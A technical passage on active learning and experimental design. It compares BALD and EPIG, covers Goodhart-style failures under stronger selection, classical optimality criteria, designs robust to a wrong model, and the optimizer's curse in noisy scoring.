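These inputs are close to the best possible by BALD's standard. The determinant of a covariance matrix is never more than the product of its diagonal entries, so no set of $M$ labels can average more than 0.347 nats per label. A learner that picks one label at a time also tends to spread its labels out this way. Once it has a label at 0.5, a second label there scores 0.203 nats, while one a hundred units away still scores 0.347.

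### Larger pools, worse labels

The same thing happens in the classification problem where BALD did far worse than random selection. Bickford Smith and colleagues used two-dimensional inputs clustered around a centre, with an S-shaped class boundary running through the middle. Their classifier used a Gaussian process and converted the function's value into a class probability. BALD became less accurate as they made the pool larger.

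The input distribution explains why. Half of the points lie within about 1.1 units of the centre, and only about 0.3% lie more than 6 units away. BALD favours these distant points because the model is uncertain about them. A pool of 100 will usually contain none of them, a pool of 1,000 about three, and a pool of 100,000 about 316, more than enough to use up a budget of 50 labels. In this model, correlations fall to 0.01 at a distance of 3, so a label 6 units out gives almost no information about points near the centre. Even complete knowledge of the region beyond 6 units could add at most 0.3 percentage points to accuracy, because only 0.3% of test points fall there.

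This is the clearest Goodhart pattern in active learning because only the optimisation pressure changes. The result gets worse when the learner maximises the same score over more candidates, even though the goal, criterion, model, label budget and input distribution stay the same.

The geometry here suggests extremal Goodhart. In a pool with few distant points, a preference for unexplored regions sensibly spreads the labels over the area where test points fall, but in a large pool it sends the learner to the edges. A fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that the criterion was ever useful, because in the Gaussian model of proxy and goal, a criterion with a negative slope also does more harm as selection becomes stricter.

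Bickford Smith and colleagues drew the pool and the test data from the same distribution, so a mismatch between them does not explain the failure. Collecting a more representative pool, the usual remedy for a mismatch, would therefore not help. A larger representative sample contains more extreme points, and BALD does not account for how rare they are.

Another remedy is to discard irrelevant candidates before selection begins. This works when someone can recognise them, as with inputs 20 units from everything else. But the learner may not know at the outset which inputs are relevant. An input that is rare in the target distribution may still share features with common ones, which makes its label useful. With high-dimensional inputs such as images, unusual examples can also be surprisingly difficult to detect from an estimate of their probability density. Outliers that a model cannot learn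 cause a separate problem.

### Measuring information about predictions

EPIG, the criterion that Bickford Smith and colleagues propose instead, builds relevance into the score. Let $x_*$ be an input drawn at random from the target distribution $p_*$, and let $y_*$ be its unknown label. Labelling a candidate $x$ may change the model's prediction of $y_*$ and so reduce its entropy. EPIG is the average reduction, over the labels $y$ that the model predicts for the candidate and over the target inputs:

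$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_*(x_*)\,p(y\mid x)}\big[H[p(y_*\mid x_*)] - H[p(y_*\mid x_*,x,y)]\big].$$

Expected information gain is the value of information under log loss, so EPIG measures a label's value to a learner that reports probabilities on target inputs and is scored by log loss. A learner scored by a different loss needs a different criterion.

The formula seems to require refitting the model for every candidate and every possible label. An earlier method from Roy and McCallum (2001), which scores candidates by the expected reduction in loss, often does need this, and it can be extremely expensive. EPIG avoids it because the expected reduction in entropy equals the mutual information between the two labels:

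$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_*(x_*)}\left[\sum_{y,\,y_*} p(y,y_*\mid x,x_*)\,\log\frac{p(y,y_*\mid x,x_*)}{p(y\mid x)\,p(y_*\mid x_*)}\right].$$

Once the parameters are fixed, the model treats the two labels as independent. Their joint probability is therefore the average of $p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)$ over the parameters, which the current model can supply. For classification, the computer estimates the score as follows:

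1. Draw $K$ parameter settings from the current model and $J$ inputs from the target distribution.
2. For each target input, multiply the predicted probabilities of the two labels under each setting, then average the products over the settings.
3. Compute the KL divergence between this joint distribution and the one that would hold if the labels were independent.
4. Average the results over the $J$ target inputs.

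In the earlier case with two equally likely parameter settings, candidate A had a 0.9 chance of being a cat under one setting and 0.1 under the other. Suppose a target input has the same two probabilities. The chance that both are cats is the average of $0.9\times0.9$ and $0.1\times0.1$, or 0.41. The chance that both are dogs is also 0.41, and each mixed outcome has probability 0.09. If the labels were independent, all four outcomes would have probability 0.25. The mutual information between the two labels, which is candidate A's EPIG for this target, is 0.320 bits, whereas its BALD score was 0.531 bits. If the two settings gave the same probabilities for every target input, candidate A would keep its BALD score but its EPIG would be zero.

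EPIG is never higher than BALD, as Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024), in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, prove by adapting a result of Bernardo's. The information that $y$ gives about the parameters and $y_*$ together can be split up in two ways. Since $y_*$ adds nothing about $y$ once the parameters are known, equating the two gives

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = \mathrm{EPIG}(x) + \mathbb{E}_{p_*(x_*)}\big[I(y;\theta\mid y_*,x,x_*)\big].$$

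The last term is the information about the parameters that $y$ would still give to someone who already knew $y_*$. It is 0.211 bits in the example. Some of this information could help with prediction, because a single noisy label doesn't reveal everything about the probabilities at a target input. But in the Gaussian process example, the last term accounts for nearly all of the BALD score.

Each candidate requires on the order of $JK$ operations, compared with $K$ for BALD in classification. With 100 parameter settings and 500 target inputs, this is 500 times as many terms. The extra work is mostly multiplication, because the model has to make predictions for each input only once per setting. In regression the two methods need comparable amounts of computation, since BALD usually needs a nested estimate there too.

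EPIG also needs samples from the target distribution, though not their labels. It can therefore be used when privacy rules prohibit labelling the target inputs but allow labelling a separate pool. If only the target class frequencies are available, the learner can reweight the pool, giving more weight to inputs that the model assigns to classes that are rarer in the pool than in the target distribution. If there is no information about the target distribution, the learner can treat the pool as a sample of target inputs.

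David MacKay had already proposed in 1992 that learners should maximise the average information about predictions on a fixed set of inputs. In the same work, he also suggested information about the parameters as a criterion. The parameter criterion, which BALD uses, became popular, while the predictive criterion received surprisingly little attention, as Bickford Smith and colleagues note.

### Results on standard datasets

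In the two-dimensional problem, EPIG performed well with the pool of 100,000 and much better than BALD. That is a fairly easy test, since the problem illustrates the fault that EPIG corrects. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore also used three datasets from the UC Irvine (UCI) repository: telescope readings with 2 classes, satellite images with 6 and speech recordings with 11. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each, with a budget of 300 labels and 20 repeats of every run. EPIG did clearly better than BALD in some cases and about equally well in the others.

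They then made three versions of MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, again with 300 labels and 20 runs.

| Version | Pool | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Curated | 4,000 images of each digit | Recognise all ten digits |
| Unbalanced | 400 images of each digit from 0 to 4, and 4,000 of each from 5 to 9 | Recognise all ten digits, equally common |
| Redundant | 4,000 images of each digit | Tell 1 from 7 |

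In the redundant version, the labelling source marked any other digit as "neither", so 80% of the pool was irrelevant to the final task. EPIG beat both BALD and random selection in all three versions. Its lead over BALD was appreciable in the first two and largest in the third. The curated version favours random selection most, because a random draw from the pool is also a random draw from the target distribution. EPIG still performed better there, which suggests that its advantage doesn't depend on a messy pool.

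EPIG still performed strongly when the learner had only the class proportions, or only the pool, in place of the target distribution. The pool-only result is surprising for the redundant version, where most of the pool is digits that don't matter. A plausible reason is that the labels carry information about the task. A learner that has to predict "1", "7" or "neither" on pool images gains nothing by learning to tell a 3 from an 8. If the labels had distinguished all ten digits, using the pool in place of the target distribution might have worked less well.

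### When nobody can observe the target

In these experiments, the learner acquires labels for the same quantity it has to predict. It cannot do this when the goal is to estimate the effect of a treatment. A patient's treatment effect is the difference between the outcome with treatment, $y(1)$, and the outcome without it, $y(0)$, and nobody can observe both for the same patient. *Causal-EPIG* (Gao, Fawkes and Sejdinovic, 2025) considers a learner with records of patients who have already been either treated or left untreated. The learner chooses whose outcome to pay to measure, for example with a biopsy, in order to estimate $\tau(x)$, the average treatment effect for patients with characteristics $x$.

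Suppose a group of patients have the same characteristics. Under the learner's beliefs, their average outcome without treatment has variance 9 and the treatment effect has variance 1. The two are independent, and the noise has variance 1. An untreated patient's outcome gives 1.151 nats of information about the model and none about the effect. A treated patient's outcome gives 1.199 nats about the model but only 0.048 about the effect, because the learner can't tell whether a good outcome came from the treatment or would have happened anyway. If the learner ranks groups by total information, it will favour those whose untreated outcomes are uncertain, even if it already knows the treatment effect in those groups.

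Two outcomes can be informative together even when each is nearly useless alone. Once the learner has one treated outcome in the group, a second treated outcome adds only 0.002 nats of information about the treatment effect, while an untreated one adds 0.164. The untreated outcome reduces uncertainty about the baseline, so the learner can better tell how much of the treated patient's outcome is due to the treatment.

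Gao and colleagues propose two criteria. Causal-EPIG-$\tau$ is the information that a measured outcome gives about the treatment effect, averaged over the target population. Causal-EPIG-$\mu$ is the information that the outcome gives about the pair $y(0)$ and $y(1)$. Causal-EPIG-$\tau$ is closer to the goal. Causal-EPIG-$\mu$ may use some labels to learn only about the baseline, but it could be more robust if the effect is hard to learn directly.

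They tested both criteria with three kinds of model and measured the root mean squared error of the estimated effects, averaged over 10 runs. In the synthetic problems, the learner started with 50 measured outcomes and chose another 800 to measure from a pool of 2,000. Causal-EPIG-$\tau$ was the best method or among the best in all of these problems, including those where the target population differed from the pool. They also used patient characteristics from two real studies, one of 747 infants and one of 813 people with HIV. Both criteria were among the best methods on this data, and Causal-EPIG-$\mu$ did particularly well. Some competing methods based on each patient's probability of receiving treatment also did well on the infant data, where the selection of treated patients was strongly biased.

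The criterion that measures the goal most directly did not always perform best. One reason may be that it relies on the model's estimate of how outcomes and effects vary together, which can be poor when data are scarce. For one of the three models, the researchers also computed the scores as if the posterior were Gaussian, although statistical tests rejected that assumption on all five datasets. Even the two studies with real patients used simulated outcomes, because the true effects would otherwise be unknown. The results favour aiming at causal quantities, but they come from settings where the important assumptions hold, such as that no hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome.

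Even "the effect of the treatment" can mean several things. *ActiveCQ* (Gao and Sejdinovic, 2025) distinguishes the average effect in the whole population, in a subgroup, among people who received a particular dose, and in a different population. Each averages over different people, so the best outcome to measure next may depend on which effect is being estimated.

### A good criterion on a bad representation

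EPIG depends on how the model relates the labels of different inputs. If the model does not represent two similar images as similar, it will treat their labels as independent, and EPIG will be low even when labelling one image would help to predict the label of the other. Recent work on image classifiers shows that this dependence is important.

These classifiers often have an encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers called its representation, and a smaller prediction head, which turns that list into class probabilities. In their 2024 paper, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommended training the encoder on unlabelled images and then keeping it fixed, so that new labels change only the head. This takes less computation. It also brings the model closer to an assumption behind BALD and EPIG, that the model will update its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, because this update is easier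 to approximate for a small head than for a whole network. With fixed encoders, BALD sometimes did worse than random selection, while EPIG gave a reliable improvement.

An encoder trained without labels, however, has no information about the task. If most images in its training pool are irrelevant, it may use most of its capacity to represent differences among them. Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth (2025), in *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools*, isolated this problem by training encoders on pools in which irrelevant images outnumbered relevant ones, with imbalance ratios of 2, 10 and 150. They then ran EPIG with each encoder on the same kind of balanced pool. Accuracy fell as the imbalance ratio of the encoder's training pool rose, even though the images EPIG could choose from were no worse.

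Their remedy is to use the labels collected so far to update the encoder every five rounds. They tested it on three tasks:

- Telling handwritten 5s from 6s in a pool dominated by pictures of clothing, with 500 labels.
- Recognising five classes of small photographs in a pool that also contained 100 irrelevant classes, with 10,000 labels.
- Detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with 6,000 labels.

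The table shows the final accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs, for an encoder trained to recognise altered copies of the same image.

| Selection | Encoder | Digits | Photographs | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fixed | 92.8 | 74.6 | 74.7 |
| EPIG | Fixed | 98.5 | 76.2 | 77.8 |
| Random | Updated | 96.2 | 77.1 | 81.7 |
| EPIG | Updated | 99.6 | 80.9 | 83.2 |

On both the photographs and the X-rays, random selection with an updated encoder beat EPIG with a fixed one. On the X-rays, switching from random selection to EPIG with the fixed encoder added about 3 points, while keeping random selection and updating the encoder added 7. On the photographs, updating the encoder increased EPIG's advantage over random selection from 1.6 points to 3.8, so a better representation also made the criterion more useful.

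EPIG failed more seriously with a second type of encoder, which compresses each image into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them. With this encoder fixed, EPIG reached 94.5% on the digits, compared with 97.3% for BALD and 97.6% for confidence sampling, which queries the image whose most likely label has the lowest probability. On the X-rays, EPIG reached 66.7%, BALD 67.6% and confidence sampling 69.9%. These results contradict Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth's claim that EPIG performs best across all the strategies they tested.

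With only four runs, EPIG's small deficit to BALD on the X-rays could be chance, but its deficit on the digits is several times the standard error. EPIG probably does worse because it relies more on the representation. BALD and confidence sampling use only the model's predictions for the candidate, whereas EPIG also uses the relationship between the candidate's label and those of the target inputs. After this encoder was updated, the three criteria came within 0.2 points of each other on the digits and within 0.9 on the X-rays.

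In the same experiments, the number of labelled images from the target classes was another poor proxy for accuracy. On the photographs, Cluster Margin with an updated encoder used 6,503 of its 10,000 labels on images from the five target classes and reached 70.5% accuracy. EPIG used only 2,215 on them and reached 80.9%. Labels from other classes can help the classifier learn where a target class ends, and after many easy pictures of aeroplanes, one more may add very little.

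On the digits, updating the encoder every five rounds gave better results than updating it every round or every ten rounds. Waiting too long leaves useful labels out of the representation, while updating too often breaks an assumption behind EPIG, which estimates the benefit of a label as if only the prediction head will change. When the encoder changes as well, the learner ends up with a different model from the one the score was based on.

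## Experimental design: optimality criteria and models that are wrong

Statisticians had to choose between learning about parameters and learning about predictions long before anyone proposed BALD or EPIG. They worked mainly with linear models, where we can calculate each criterion exactly and compare it with the goal.

In a linear model, a measurement $y$ at an input $x$ is a weighted sum of $k$ known functions of $x$, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$:

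$$y = \beta^\top f(x) + \varepsilon.$$

For a straight line, $f(x)=(1,x)$ and $k=2$. For a quadratic curve, $f(x)=(1,x,x^2)$ and $k=3$. The experimenter knows $f$ and wants to estimate the coefficients $\beta$. A design specifies the share $w_i$ of the $n$ measurements to take at each input $x_i$, and its information matrix is

$$M = \sum_i w_i\, f(x_i)f(x_i)^\top.$$

The least-squares estimates of the coefficients have covariance matrix $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{n}M^{-1}$. The prediction at $x$ has variance $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{n}d(x)$, where $d(x)=f(x)^\top M^{-1}f(x)$. Neither depends on the measured values, so the experimenter can compare designs before measuring anything.

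A good design makes $M^{-1}$ small, but a matrix can be small in several senses. Statisticians label the resulting criteria with letters.

| Criterion | What the best design minimises |
|---|---|
| D | The determinant of $M^{-1}$, which sets the volume of the confidence region for the coefficients |
| A | The trace of $M^{-1}$, which is proportional to the average variance of the coefficients |
| c | The variance of one chosen combination of coefficients, such as the slope alone |
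| G | The largest value of $d(x)$, for the worst prediction in the region |
| I (or V) | The average value of $d(x)$ over the region |

A practical advantage of D-optimality is that its ranking of designs doesn't depend on the units of $x$, because changing the units multiplies every design's determinant by the same factor. The A-optimality ranking can depend on the units. For a quadratic on the interval from −1 to 1, the A-optimal design takes half its measurements at 0 and a quarter at each end. If the experimenter records the same inputs in units a tenth as large, so that they run from −10 to 10, the A-optimal design takes 91% of its measurements at 0.

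### D-optimality as information gain

Suppose the experimenter's prior beliefs about the coefficients are Gaussian with covariance matrix $S$. After $n$ measurements, the posterior covariance is $(S^{-1}+\tfrac{n}{\sigma^2}M)^{-1}$, whatever the measured values. A Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ has entropy $\tfrac12\ln\det(2\pi e\Sigma)$, so the expected information gain about the coefficients is

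$$\mathrm{EIG}_\beta = \tfrac12\ln\det\!\Big(I+\tfrac{n}{\sigma^2}SM\Big).$$

With many measurements or a vague prior, the identity matrix $I$ becomes negligible. The information gain then reduces to $\tfrac12\ln\det M$ plus terms that are the same for every design, so maximising it gives the D-optimal design. In a linear Gaussian model, BALD is therefore a Bayesian version of the D criterion.

A learner that chooses one measurement at a time by information gain measures wherever its prediction is most uncertain, because the noise is the same everywhere. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, point out that the sequence of inputs doesn't depend on the measured values and approaches the D-optimal design in the long run. The learner will therefore keep measuring in the same places however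 badly its model fits.

### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

The design that maximises information about the coefficients also minimises the worst-case prediction variance. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that a design is D-optimal if and only if it is G-optimal, and that this happens exactly when the largest value of $d(x)$ equals $k$, the number of coefficients.

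The proof is short:

1. The average of $d(x)$ over a design's own measurements is always $k$, because $\sum_i w_i d(x_i)$ is the trace of $M^{-1}M$. The largest value of $d(x)$ can therefore never be below $k$.
2. If the experimenter moves a small share of the measurements to a new input $x$, taking it evenly from the rest, $\ln\det M$ initially changes at the rate $d(x)-k$.
3. For a D-optimal design no such move can help, so $d(x)\le k$ everywhere. The maximum is then exactly $k$, the lowest possible.
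4. Conversely, if the maximum is $k$, no small move helps. Since $\ln\det M$ is concave, a design that no small move can improve is the best of all.

In the theorem, the shares can be any fractions. With $N$ measurements they have to be multiples of $1/N$, and the best designs under the two criteria can then differ, though Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that rounding the ideal design worsens the result only by a factor that approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The theorem also concerns the worst prediction only among inputs where measurement is possible, so it gives no guarantee for a prediction at 3 if measurements can be made only between −1 and 1.

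The guarantee does not extend to the average prediction either. For a quadratic on the interval from −1 to 1, the D-optimal and I-optimal designs both measure only at −1, 0 and 1, but in different proportions. The table gives their prediction variance in units of $\sigma^2/n$ and, for comparison, that of a uniform spread of measurements, which is roughly what a large random sample would provide.

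| Design | Shares at −1, 0 and 1 | Average variance | Largest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| D- and G-optimal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.40 | 3 |
| I-optimal | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 2.13 | 4 |
| Uniform | spread over the interval | 3.00 | 9 |

A quadratic fitted to three inputs passes through the average measurement at each, so the variance at an input with share $w$ of the measurements is $1/w$. The D-optimal design has a variance of 3 at all three inputs. The I-optimal design has a variance of 4 at the ends and 2 in the middle, which is a good trade-off when every part of the interval counts equally.

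An experimenter who wants a low average variance but uses the D-optimal design needs 12.5% more measurements than with the I-optimal design to reach the same average variance. This mismatch is mild, and the D-optimal design still does better than uniform sampling by both measures. EPIG is the Bayesian analogue of the I criterion, using entropy instead of variance. The large gaps between BALD and EPIG occurred with more flexible models.

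### A straight line fitted to a curve

All of these results assume the model is right. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, assumed it is always somewhat wrong. An experimenter who fits a straight line usually knows the true relationship bends, but hopes it bends little over the region of interest. The fitted line then has both variance, from noisy measurements, and bias, because a straight line cannot match a curve.

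Suppose the true function is $\beta_0+\beta_1x+\gamma x^2$, the region runs from −1 to 1, and the design is symmetric about 0. Let $m$ be the average of $x^2$ over the design. The curvature raises the fitted line by $\gamma m$ on average, so its bias at $x$ is $\gamma(m-x^2)$. Averaged over the region, the squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1+\frac{1}{3m}\Big)+\gamma^2\Big(m^2-\frac{2m}{3}+\frac15\Big).$$

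The D, A, G and I criteria depend only on the variance, which falls as $m$ rises. For a straight line on this interval, they all give the same design, with half the measurements at −1 and half at 1. Switching from D- to I-optimality therefore doesn't help. Although the I criterion measures the goal directly, the experimenter calculates it from a model that leaves out the curvature.

With all measurements at the endpoints, $m=1$ and the average error is $1.33\sigma^2/n+0.533\gamma^2$. With uniform sampling, $m=1/3$ and the average error is $2\sigma^2/n+0.089\gamma^2$. The endpoint design has the lower error only when $\gamma^2$ is below $1.5\sigma^2/n$, a threshold that falls as the number of measurements grows. If $\gamma=0.3\sigma$, the two designs have equal error at about 17 measurements.

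| Measurements | Error with endpoints ($\sigma^2$) | Error with uniform sampling ($\sigma^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.181 | 0.208 |
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.049 | 0.010 |

More data reduces the error of both designs, but the error from the endpoint design levels off at six times that from uniform sampling.

The endpoint design also provides no way to detect that the line is wrong. The fitted line passes exactly through the average measurement at −1 and the average at 1, so the residuals contain only noise, however strong the curvature is and however many measurements the experimenter takes.

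Box and Draper calculated the best spread $\sqrt m$ for different balances of variance and bias. It is 0.58 if bias is the only error, 0.62 if the two contribute equally, and 0.72 if variance contributes four times as much as bias. The table shows the gains and losses from each spread.

| Spread $\sqrt m$ | Variance, in units of $\sigma^2/n$ | Squared bias, in units of $\gamma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.533 |
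| 0.72 | 1.64 | 0.123 |
| 0.62 | 1.87 | 0.091 |
| 0.58 | 2.00 | 0.089 |

If the true relationship is a straight line, the uniform design has 50% more variance than the endpoint design. A spread of 0.72 raises the variance by only 23% and removes over three quarters of the squared bias.

Box and Draper concluded that the best design in a typical situation is very close to the one that ignores variance. By "typical" they meant that the experimenter has chosen a polynomial for which bias and variance are about equal, a definition they admitted is imprecise. The conclusion doesn't require an exact balance, since even the spread of 0.72 is far from the unlimited spread that minimising variance alone would require if the experimenter could measure anywhere.

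They also proved that if someone fits a polynomial of degree $d_1$ and the truth has degree $d_2$, the average squared bias is smallest when the design's moments up to order $d_1+d_2$ match those of a uniform distribution over the region. A large random sample from the region approximately meets this condition even when $d_2$ is unknown, which helps explain why random selection is hard to beat when the model is wrong.

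Other designs also meet the condition, and may be better than uniform sampling at revealing the error. For a line fitted to a quadratic, a design that puts 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 of the points at −1, 0 and 1 has the same average error as uniform sampling. But the curvature adds $0.222n\gamma^2$ to its expected sum of squared residuals, compared with $0.089n\gamma^2$ under uniform sampling and nothing when all the points are at the endpoints. Box and Draper recommended first finding the designs with low average error, then picking those that give the most sensitive test of the model's fit.

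### Bayesian design with a wrong model

A wrong model can also undermine Bayesian design, because the experimenter uses the same model to choose the data and to learn from them. Sloman and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments in which the true function was quadratic and the test inputs were uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. Each experiment compared a learner that took 100 measurements chosen by expected information gain with one that took 100 at random. When the fitted model was quadratic or cubic, information gain led to good predictions sooner, but both methods ended at the same accuracy. When the fitted model was a straight line, information gain did worse than random selection, and the excess error tended to grow with the distance between the true function and the best line.

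The same thing happened in a simulation of people choosing between gambles. The fitted model was expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each payoff by its probability. When the simulated people followed that theory, choosing questions by information gain found the best parameters faster. But it led to systematically worse predictions than random questions did when they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better.

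Sloman and colleagues suggest assuming more noise than there is. In the straight-line experiment, raising the assumed standard deviation tenfold eliminated the disadvantage. The improvement was nearly identical when they repeated the test with the inputs chosen under the original noise assumption, so little of it came from better data. It probably arose because they scored predictions by log loss, which penalizes errors in the mean less when the model predicts a wide spread. The fitted line would change little unless the prior carried much weight, so the remedy may not help much if someone needs accurate point predictions. If the original model was right, assuming extra noise weakens the conclusions an experimenter can draw from limited data, as the researchers acknowledge.

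Generalised Bayesian inference offers a more flexible way to rely less on the model. It replaces the usual update with

$$\pi(\theta\mid x,y)\propto\pi(\theta)\exp\big(-\omega\,\ell_\theta(x,y)\big),$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is a loss that measures how badly parameter setting $\theta$ fits the data, and $\omega$ is a learning rate. Setting $\omega=1$ and using the negative log-likelihood as the loss gives Bayes' rule. In a linear Gaussian model, the same loss with $\omega=0.2$ is equivalent to assuming five times the noise variance. For a straight line, the most informative inputs are then still the endpoints, so this version doesn't fix the design that Box and Draper warned about.

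Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, mostly use a loss that gives less weight to measurements far from what the model predicts. Their criterion, the Gibbs expected information gain, also gives less weight to such outcomes when the learner chooses its next input. They tested it with outliers in the data and with a wrong noise distribution. In one task, the learner had to locate two hidden sources from 30 measurements of signal strength. Their method located them more accurately than standard design when some data were corrupted, and about as accurately when the model was right.

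In a pharmacokinetic task, the learner chose five time points at which to measure the concentration of a drug in patients. With $\omega=0.2$, the method often did best when the model was wrong, but it learned more slowly than standard design when the model was right. A larger $\omega$ could narrow that gap, but often made the method less robust. The experimenter has to set $\omega$ before having any data from which to judge what value is needed, and Barlas and colleagues note that very few methods exist for choosing it.

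They also discuss an earlier approach, *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023), which uses a flexible description of the true process to predict the data and a loss-based update to learn from them. They object that the learner's conclusions then assume a different kind of data from the kind it expects. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) objects more broadly to methods that insert generalised posteriors into the information-gain formula, calling them ad hoc. It treats design as a max–min problem, in which the experimenter chooses the design with the best result under the least favourable process considered. Such a design can't have a higher expected information gain under the original model than the standard choice, so if that model is right, the experimenter usually gives up some information.

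Using two models on purpose can still make sense. Overstall and McGree, in *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model* (2019), calculate a design's expected loss under a "designer model" separate from the model the experimenter will fit. Box and Draper did much the same when they fitted a line and evaluated designs under a quadratic. For nonlinear models that may not match reality, the resulting designs look like a compromise between standard designs and ones that spread measurements evenly over the space. If the fitted model is right, spreading measurements more evenly loses some precision, as in the straight-line example. The experimenter also needs a reasonable idea of how the model might fail.

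### Representative data and errors that cancel

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, aim at prediction error directly. Let $f^\star$ be the true function, $\bar f$ the best approximation in the model family, and $\hat f$ the function the learner has fitted. The average squared error on target inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f-f^\star)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(\bar f-f^\star)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(\hat f-\bar f)^2]+2\,\mathbb{E}[(\bar f-f^\star)(\hat f-\bar f)].$$

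The learner can't change the error of the best approximation. Its choice of data affects the distance between $\hat f$ and $\bar f$ and the last term, which is negative when the two errors partly cancel. In the straight-line example, the endpoint design's squared bias of $0.533\gamma^2$ consists of $0.089\gamma^2$ from using a line at all and $0.444\gamma^2$ from fitting the wrong line. The last term is zero here, as it always is for linear models with squared error.

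The paper proposes two criteria. R-I multiplies expected information gain by a factor that favours inputs which make the selected data more like the target distribution. R-IDeA multiplies the R-I score by a second factor, which favours inputs where the fitted function differs from another function trained to fit the data while disagreeing with the fitted one. This second factor is meant to find inputs where the errors cancel.

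In three simulated tasks with wrong models, R-IDeA made the best predictions once the researchers had chosen suitable settings. When the model was right, they found no lasting disadvantage to using R-IDeA. All the methods reached similar errors on the polynomial task, and R-IDeA learned faster than random selection in the other two.

The explanation for these gains is less convincing. In one task, which fitted a line to a quadratic, the cancellation term is exactly zero, so R-IDeA's advantage there must have come from fitting a line closer to the best one. The paper also claims to prove that a large enough gap between $\hat f$ and $\bar f$ guarantees the desired property at an input, that $\bar f$ lies between $\hat f$ and the truth. But the size of the gap doesn't determine its direction. If the truth is 0, the best approximation $\bar f$ is 1 and the fitted value $\hat f$ is −5, the gap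 is large but $\bar f$ does not lie between $\hat f$ and the truth.

R-IDeA is also sensitive to its settings. With some settings, it did worse than random selection both in locating sound sources and in the pharmacokinetic task. When Barlas and colleagues ran it on their own pharmacokinetic task, its error was so much higher than the other methods' that they left it off the plot. However, the models were wrong in different ways. Tang and colleagues used the wrong curve for drug concentration, while Barlas and colleagues used outliers and the wrong noise distribution.

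## Errors in the score: noise, outliers and biased samples

A learner can target the right quantity and still choose badly if it scores the candidates incorrectly. Random errors come from estimating expected information gain with a limited number of samples. Systematic errors arise when the model treats noise as learnable, or when it has already drawn the wrong conclusion from a biased set of labels.

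### The best score is usually too high

Suppose every candidate in a pool is equally useful, and the errors in their scores are independent and normal with mean zero. One candidate then gets the highest score by luck alone, and that score overstates its usefulness.

| Candidates | Average overstatement, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

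Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. It occurs even when each estimate is correct on average, and the proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, is short. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ its estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate $w$ and the option with the highest true value $b$. Then

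$$V_w-\mu_w \;\ge\; V_w-\mu_b \;\ge\; V_b-\mu_b.$$

The first inequality holds because no true value exceeds $\mu_b$, and the second because no estimate exceeds $V_w$. The right-hand side averages zero, so the average overstatement on the left can't be negative.

An overrated winner may still be the best choice. In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. On average, it exceeds the true value of the chosen option by 0.54. The original paper gave this figure as 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, but Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old numbers, which match the average gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the best option. The other 0.32 of the 0.54 is the average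 loss from choosing by noisy estimates. Choosing at random would lose 1 on average.

A learner uses scores only to rank candidates, so inflating them all by the same amount does no harm. But when some scores are noisier than others, a bad candidate can rank first because of a large error in its score. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with five actions worth \$10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of \$2, and five worth −\$20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of \$100. The highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions about 90% of the time. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal points out that one charity may likewise rank above another because its estimate is more uncertain. In active learning, scores are often least reliable for unusual inputs, where the model has little data.

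Errors that all candidates share do less damage than independent errors. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winning estimate is too high 75% of the time. If they are identical, it is too high only half the time, and the overstatement is zero on average. This is a reason to score every candidate with the same sample of parameter settings, so that some of the sampling error cancels in the ranking.

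Close contests produce most of the overstatement. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) considers scores that add up over many steps. If $K$ contenders have running totals $u_k$ and their next results are $Y_k$, the highest total is expected to rise by

$$\varphi_K(u)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k(u_k+Y_k)\big]-\max_k u_k.$$

When two candidates' scores have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, the higher score exceeds the higher true value by an average of 0.56 if the true values are equal, but by 0.001 if they differ by 4. A learner that can take more samples should therefore use them on the candidates near the top of its ranking.

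Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about the true values. Suppose the true scores in a pool are roughly normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and a candidate's estimate $V$ has error variance $\sigma^2$. The corrected score is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m).$$

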